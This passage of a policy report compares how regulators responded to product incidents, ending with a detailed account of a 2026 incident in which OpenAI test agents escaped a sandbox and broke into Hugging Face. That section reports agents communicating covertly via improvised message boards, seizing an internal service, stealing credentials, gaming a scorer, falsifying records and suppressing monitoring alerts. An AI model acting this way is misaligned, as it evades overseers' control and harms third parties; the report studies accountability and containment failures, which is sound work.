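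The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 and later refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported on 26 May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. On 1 September, lawyers for some of the families announced that payments from a second fund, of $444.5 million, were about to begin. The two funds total $944.5 million (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*), or about $2.7 million for each person who died.

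The appeals court's opinion attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026) describes software that pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from one sensor. The two accounts are compatible, since the first concerns what Boeing told people and the second what the aircraft did. Even when the physical cause is settled, people can describe it in ways that emphasise the pilots or the manufacturer.

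### What made one response faster than the other

| Step | Tylenol | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| First official warning to users | 1 | 9 |
| Product out of use across the United States | 6 | 135 |
| Federal requirement for a permanent fix | 37 | 751 |
| New statute | 379 | 790 |

*Days after the first deaths.*

Knowing the cause does not by itself explain these differences. By mid-November 2018, Boeing and the FAA had a better understanding of how MCAS had behaved than the FDA ever had of the Tylenol poisoner. Boeing and the FAA disagreed with their critics about whether pilots could compensate for the fault, a dispute that analysis left open until a second crash settled it.

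Boeing also had more to lose than Johnson & Johnson, which could withdraw its Tylenol capsules without admitting a fault and kept its tablets on sale. A grounding took Boeing's best-selling aircraft out of service and implied that the company had built it badly. The permanent fix for Tylenol was a seal that packaging firms already sold, while Boeing had to rewrite flight software and prove that it was safe.

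The FDA's later rules on capsules offer a closer comparison, because the agency, its legal authority and the danger stayed the same. After the deaths of 1986, the FDA did not require two tamper-resistant features on packages of unsealed capsules until February 1989. After those of 1991, it proposed in January 1994 that manufacturers also seal the capsules, but this became compulsory only with the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998). Nobody seriously disputed how the victims had died, but the later poisonings caused less national alarm and no longer had an obvious remedy that everyone supported. The agency considered banning hard capsules, and the manufacturers' association opposed this because some medicines work only in that form.

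A settled cause can therefore lead to a rule in five weeks or in more than seven years. Tylenol and the 737 MAX differ in the price of the fix, the industry's attitude, the manufacturer's responsibility and the technical difficulty, so comparing them cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Both are also famous, and a fair test would have to include incidents that had equally clear causes but led to no new rule and that few people now remember. Even a cheap fix that an industry accepts does not guarantee a rule. Carmakers widely adopted brake override after Toyota's recalls, but NHTSA never made it compulsory.

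## Deaths and injuries involving self-driving cars and chatbots

Arizona barred Uber from testing self-driving cars eight days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise 22 days after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. When families began to blame chatbots for teenagers' suicides, no agency could do the same, because a company needed no permit to offer a chatbot. The families sued, and legislators had to write new laws.

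### Uber in Tempe

A self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she wheeled a bicycle across a wide road at night. AP's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019) called hers the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle.

Uber's software classified the pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking so that false alarms would not stop the car.

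The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had good reason to expect inattention. In about the ten months before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed the video of Vasquez at work before the crash.

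Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber had stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, so the governor's suspension a week later had no immediate effect except that the company could no longer choose when to return. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. According to Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. The simulation is weak evidence of general safety, because the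 engineers already knew what the software had to recognise.

In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash may have contributed to this decision, but the division had been losing money for years and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business.

The effect on other firms was small and brief. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, continued testing and opened a paid service near Phoenix that December. Two weeks after the crash, California let rules take effect that allowed tests with nobody in the car. A bill to ease federal rules for automated vehicles failed in the Senate, but some Democratic senators had objected to it before Herzberg's death.

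Safety regulation changed little. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary. NHTSA (2020) responded in March 2020, but the assessments were still voluntary three and a half years later, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian. The NTSB also criticised Arizona because, 20 months after the crash, the state still didn't review companies' safety plans before letting them test.

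### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes her injuries as serious.

Engineers soon agreed that the car had moved because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and was designed to pull over after one. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November. The dispute over what the company had told officials lasted longer.

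Cruise met several agencies on 3 October and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection interfered in some meetings. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete version. According to Luu, an engineer who published an outline of the later investigation, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that it had seen only part of the video and had learned about the dragging from another agency.

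Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, conducted that investigation, interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. According to the account Cruise published, the evidence did not establish that its staff had intended to deceive regulators in the 3 October briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise. These criticisms are more convincing than the finding on intent, because a law firm has little reason to invent faults in its own client.

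Cruise's written reports caused it more legal trouble than its briefings. Federal rules required prompt reports of such crashes. The 30-day report to NHTSA mentioned the dragging, as Smith points out, but earlier ones had left it out. Three penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | June | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September | $1.5 million |
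| Justice Department | November | $500,000, under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties against Cruise, like Toyota's largest, were for what the company had said or left out rather than for the defect itself.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million. The loss of the business cost far more, as GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after California suspended its permits. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December.

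GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Nobody can tell whether GM would have stayed without the crash. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable incident, so cost alone could persuade a carmaker to leave.

Waymo kept its permits and probably gained from Cruise's absence. In March 2024, California let the company extend its paid service to Los Angeles. By November 2025, CBS News reported, Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and the DMV had just enlarged the area where it could drive.

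### Why a permit mattered

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether a manufacturer's driverless vehicles may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares (CPUC 2026, a staff decision that approved a Waymo application in August).

Under its rules, the DMV could suspend a permit immediately if it judged the vehicles unsafe or if the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information, and it gave both reasons when it suspended Cruise on 24 October 2023. The DMV did not have to prove a defect, as NHTSA must to order a recall, or decide whether Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel's report came out three months later. Cruise could not run its cars without a human at the wheel until it satisfied the DMV, so the company, rather than the agency,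 was harmed by any delay.

Arizona had no proper application process and still acted sooner than California, so a state can act quickly without a permit system. But California's permit had the advantage of letting the state treat missing information as a reason for suspension. This matters most when the cause of an incident is disputed, because the company usually holds the evidence. The permit also let the DMV set conditions for the company's return.

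New legislation took longer and dealt partly with older problems. A member of the California Assembly introduced AB 1777 in January 2024, three months after the Cruise crash, and it became law that September. It lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and lets emergency officials order such cars out of an area. Neither power would have prevented the dragging. San Francisco's police and fire departments had complained before the crash about the problems these powers address, including robotaxis blocking fire engines. The crash may have helped the bill, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

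The California DMV later added the emergency zones to its own rules. It can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a zone, Sierra Daily News reported. The agency wrote in its statement of reasons that it had changed one draft provision after commenters objected that the provision went beyond AB 1777.

### Waymo loses the freeways in 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The company said they caused no injuries or collisions. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless trips on the state's freeways because of how its cars had behaved around roadworks and police, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026,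 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

These incidents were the latest in a series. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in May over the same problem, and that in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen intrusions into closed work zones. The DMV concluded that the company's earlier corrections had not worked. The video probably added to the pressure on the agency, but the documented pattern already gave it grounds to act.

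Waymo argued that the events were largely isolated and said its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers. But a car can be safer than a human on average and still be dangerous in one situation, such as roadworks, so the DMV's narrow restriction made more sense than a full suspension. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume freeway service, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

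The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cruise had done much the same in 2023. A company that uses the same software everywhere would struggle to explain why cars one state considers unsafe should keep driving in another. One state's permit decision can therefore affect a company nationwide, even if it does not affect that company's rivals.

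### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His death became widely known only in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August.

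In both cases, most people learned of the death from a lawsuit, so they heard the family's explanation before any other. The NTSB investigated the crash that killed Herzberg and published a neutral account of it, but no public body investigates suicides linked to chatbots in the same way.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered Setzer's case in April 2025. Its *Companion chatbots* (2025) reproduces some of his messages, as reported by the *New York Times*. When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot told him not to talk that way. In their last exchange, it urged him to "come home" to it. His mother's lawyers could present that last message as encouragement. But the model might have been continuing a romantic story without recognising what he meant, which would be a serious failure of a different kind.

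The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI replied that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still make things worse elsewhere in a long conversation. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

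### What would show that a chatbot caused a death

A growing number of such deaths would not by itself show that chatbots cause suicide. About 10 in every 100,000 Americans in their late teens die by suicide each year. If 10 million of them used chatbots, about 1,000 users a year would die by suicide even if the chatbots had no effect. Some would have discussed their plans with a chatbot. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use chatbots. This is difficult because lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to use them.

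A court has to decide whether a company contributed to one person's death. In California, the family generally has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor, but it need not be the only cause. Chat logs are much better evidence of this than population statistics because they record what the chatbot said and when. However, they cannot show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot.

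Before a court reaches that issue, it may have to decide whether a chatbot is legally a product. Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that law. The families argue that the defects lie in design decisions, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate. As of 1 December 2026, ChatGPT's legal status was still a central question in 33 coordinated lawsuits before a San Francisco judge, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

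In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, including product liability claims based on the app's design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury never decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

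Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of promising safety it did not provide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The harms listed in the suits include suicides, dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and the Hugging Face break-in. A deception claim is easier to prove because a state generally has to show that a company's statements were misleading, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death.

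### What the companies changed for minors

OpenAI announced parental controls within a week of the Raine lawsuit and released them on 29 September 2025, five weeks after the complaint. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI said the work had started before the lawsuit, which may be true, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the release. OpenAI also began building a system to estimate users' ages.

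Character.AI added a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline around the time Garcia sued, and a separate model for teenagers two months later. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. At the time of the announcement, the company was facing several lawsuits, California had just passed a chatbot law, and two senators had introduced a federal bill the previous day to ban AI companions for minors. The company's decision therefore cannot be attributed to Setzer's death alone.

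The Federal Trade Commission also questioned companies that neither family had sued. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and Snap, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

### The history of SB 243

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, 100 days after Garcia's lawsuit and nearly seven months before the Raines'. Plural Policy's *SB 243* records that the Senate passed the bill on 3 June, before Raine's story was public, so his death could not have been its origin.

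There is much stronger evidence that Setzer's death influenced the bill. Padilla cited his death as a reason for the bill, and Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. The bill also came after the publicity, and one of its main requirements addressed the danger that Garcia had described.

After the Raines sued, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam's death, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla reported. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate approved the amended version 33 to 3 the next day, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 243*. With margins that large, the bill would probably have passed without the letter. The subject was also in the news because Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

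Public attention did not make the bill stricter. The version that the committee considered in April would have:

- restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that keep users engaged
- reminded every user at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human
- required regular outside audits
- required companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts
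- let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation

The final law kept the suicide procedure and the right to sue, but dropped the audits and the restriction on rewards. By September, the general notice applied only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading*, 2025). The three-hour reminders remained only for users the company knows are minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

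On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using any companion chatbot. The bill was introduced in February 2025, so both bills predated the Raine lawsuit and benefited from the same publicity. Their different outcomes suggest that a bill's content, and industry's opposition to it, still mattered a great deal.

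New York enacted a chatbot law in May 2025, before California's and before the Raine lawsuit. Like California's, it requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition of a companion chatbot is slightly broader, since it does not mention whether the system remembers users or starts conversations.

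Padilla soon tried to strengthen his own law, SB 243. His SB 300 came before the same committee on 13 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 243 took effect (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB243* lists two more bills from the same session, one on chatbots in toys. An enacted law can give legislators something to amend, much as a new agency can keep an issue on the political agenda after public attention has moved on.

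### What sped the rules up

| Start of publicity or incident | Official restriction | Days between them | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 18 March 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's testing | 8 | Governor's instruction |
| Cruise crash, 2 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits | 22 | Existing permit |
| Waymo cars enter roadworks, 5 November 2026 | California bars Waymo from freeways | 6 | Existing permit |
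| Setzer lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Governor signs SB 243 | 356 | New statute, drafted afterwards |
| Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Governor signs SB 243 | 48 | New statute, already drafted |

The best-supported explanation for the differences in speed is that some regulators already had the authority to act. The DMV's rules allowed it to suspend the company's cars, and the agency cited those rules when it did, so timing is not the only evidence for this explanation. But some of the gap between robotaxis and chatbots exists because suspending one company's cars is a much smaller step than regulating a whole industry.

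The 48 days between the Raine lawsuit and California's law do not show that the lawsuit made the law come sooner. The bill was already more than halfway through the legislature when the suit was filed, and the legislative calendar required the governor to decide by mid-October regardless of the news. A ready bill made a quick law possible, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

A named victim seems to matter more to legislators than to agencies. Lawmakers discussed Setzer's death after his mother brought it to them. The DMV suspended Cruise although few people learned the injured woman's name, and it restricted Waymo over incidents with no known victim. Newspapers around the world printed Herzberg's name, but Arizona still had no safety review for test vehicles 20 months after she died.

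## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, yet California sued OpenAI over it less than four months after the company admitted responsibility. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general also opened inquiries. OpenAI and its critics agree on most of what the AI agents did, but disagree about how much to blame the models and how much to blame the people who let the tests continue.

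In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and the other was a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI ran many copies of each as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

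The agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face said they had also accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models and data, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

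### From the first warning to the last shutdown

OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The dates below come from the company's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training gain forbidden internet access. An internal team sees one of them using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to ExploitGym agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
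| 4–6 July | Agents overload an internal software service, and staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
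| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It stops ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family still active and shuts it down |

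The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, staff had found that agents controlled the service that supplied them with software. They fixed the flaw, but the agents got out again the next day through a different flaw in the same service. Leveson and Turner, writing about the Therac-25, had warned against fixing flaws one at a time.

OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But the staff who handled the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted, had already traced it to agents using such a board.

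OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, 55 days after the first warning. Critics correctly count 64 days from that warning to the last shutdown, but this overstates how long the dangerous test continued, because the version OpenAI found on 29 July was little used.

### What each disclosure added

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it announced the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the safety filters rejected the material because it contained real attack commands. They then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

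OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. It also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the agents' actions inside OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

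OpenAI had also volunteered some information before it had to. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, credits it with publishing on 20 July a list of earlier containment failures, including one in which a model left its sandbox and posted on a public website.

On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had never meant to release the "pre-release" model and that agents had used four accounts on other online services. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a technical account that ran to 23 pages when printed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI employees told a security conference on 5 August that agents had been using improvised message boards since May. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* uses that talk to reconstruct how the two companies found the connection. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

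The fullest account of what OpenAI's staff had decided came on 26 August, 36 days after the company's admission. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the account still left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

According to Xinhua, California's complaint also alleged in November that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

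Many people had formed an opinion before these later facts came out. When 15 state attorneys general demanded in early August that OpenAI preserve its evidence, the public account was still mostly about what the models had done.

### What METR investigated and what it left out

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used that board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

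METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's first one. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they assumed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could avoid detection. But OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the agents could have passed without breaking into anything.

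OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how much of either company's systems the agents had compromised
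- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern

The warning in late May fell outside the dates agreed for METR's review. The June alert and the July restart fell within them, but METR asked about the agents rather than the staff. Its report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of whether managers should have stopped them.

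OpenAI paid METR nothing, but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to the report's conclusions had been removed. It also admitted that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of its drafting and editing choices. The NTSB, by contrast, can investigate without an invitation and compel companies to produce evidence.

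There was also too much material for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records, although the cases METR found were obvious tests. These weaknesses matter more for METR's account of individual agents' reasoning than for the basic sequence of events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed from their own systems.

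### Misaligned models or bad management

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly describes a problem of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued something their developers did not intend. It names four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

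Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject that description in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, which draws on their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that OpenAI's managers set the goals, loosened the controls and ignored the warnings, so the incident was an ordinary failure of safeguards. They fear that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved will help the company present the incident as new and unforeseeable.

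The two sides are partly answering different questions. OpenAI's four patterns concern the behaviour and the fault, while Nguyen and colleagues focus on the decision that let the fault do harm. OpenAI partly blames the models, but it also admits that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident and that it should have responded to some of them sooner.

OpenAI's own tests also support the case against its management. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company calculates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this calculation, like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash,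 was made with hindsight.

Others have criticised the design of the sandbox. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert, said in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* that OpenAI had given indirect internet access to an agent built for attack. OpenAI replies that the agents used previously unknown flaws. This defence is reasonable for the first escape but weaker for the one on 8 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the same service.

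Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless overstate their case in two places. They attach METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but those figures describe the board that agents set up on 8 July. This makes the June decision look worse than the evidence warrants. They also write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. Staff could have stopped the test, but when they tried to contain the agents while letting it continue, the attempt failed within a day.

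The models' behaviour still matters, because agents in the same situation acted differently. Some read the message board, called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and declined to join. If training can make such refusals more common, it could help prevent another break-in, as could better management.

The two explanations may be connected. OpenAI reports that the research model was in training while agents had the first message board and unauthorised internet access. Training also rewarded some forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat later. If so, the team that noticed the problem in late May had a chance both to stop a dangerous test and to keep the model from learning the behaviour.

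OpenAI's legal liability depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the break-in. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that METR had reported a few months earlier that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, cites media reports suggesting that someone had warned OpenAI about its training methods. The strongest evidence would come from inside OpenAI, showing who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew about the earlier warnings. State subpoenas may produce this evidence.

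In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Nguyen and colleagues treat the dismissals as further evidence of bad management. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had not fired them over safety concerns, while the researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. The dismissals may show something about how OpenAI treats disagreement, but they are poor evidence about decisions made between May and July.

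### Investigations and lawsuits

| Date in 2026 | Reaction |
|---|---|
| July | Technology companies announce a voluntary AI safety alliance |
| 29 July | The campaign group Public Citizen writes to Congress |
| 3 August | Reports appear that 15 Republican attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep its evidence |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general announces a subpoena |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions |
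| 30 September | California serves a subpoena, and the *New York Times* reports an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal investigations |

People quickly used the incident to argue for existing proposals. Commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face while it was under attack, so its reliance on GLM-5.2 became an argument for open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies then announced their alliance. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* argued instead that voluntary industry measures cannot replace government rules. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported calls in Washington, Berlin and London to slow AI development.

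Some official statements were inaccurate. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was never available to the public. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an inquiry into a "massive" data breach, but Hugging Face counted five affected customer datasets. These errors could mislead the public about what happened, though they don't undermine the case for investigating.

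Republicans led the earliest action. *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* (Park, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general headed the group. Democratic-led California joined later, so concern about the incident crossed party lines. Nguyen and colleagues also list Montana and Florida among the states making inquiries.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. Bonta relies on two broad laws, neither written for AI. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights shared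 by a community.

He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also asks for $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the business-practices law. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total, and the court order could matter more than the penalty. If it instead counted a million customers who had relied on misleading promises, they would owe $5 billion.

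In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Those reports may also help California, since much of the public evidence about the ignored warnings comes from them. A company that expects its reports to be used against it in a complaint has a reason to publish less after the next incident.

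Besides the break-in, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The allegation about undisclosed incidents may be easier to prove than any theory about why the models misbehaved, and Toyota and Cruise both paid penalties for misleading statements.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption in the EU's AI Act might cover such tests. An investigation would help settle whether the Act applies to a model that its developer never puts on sale.

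### Why there was still no new law

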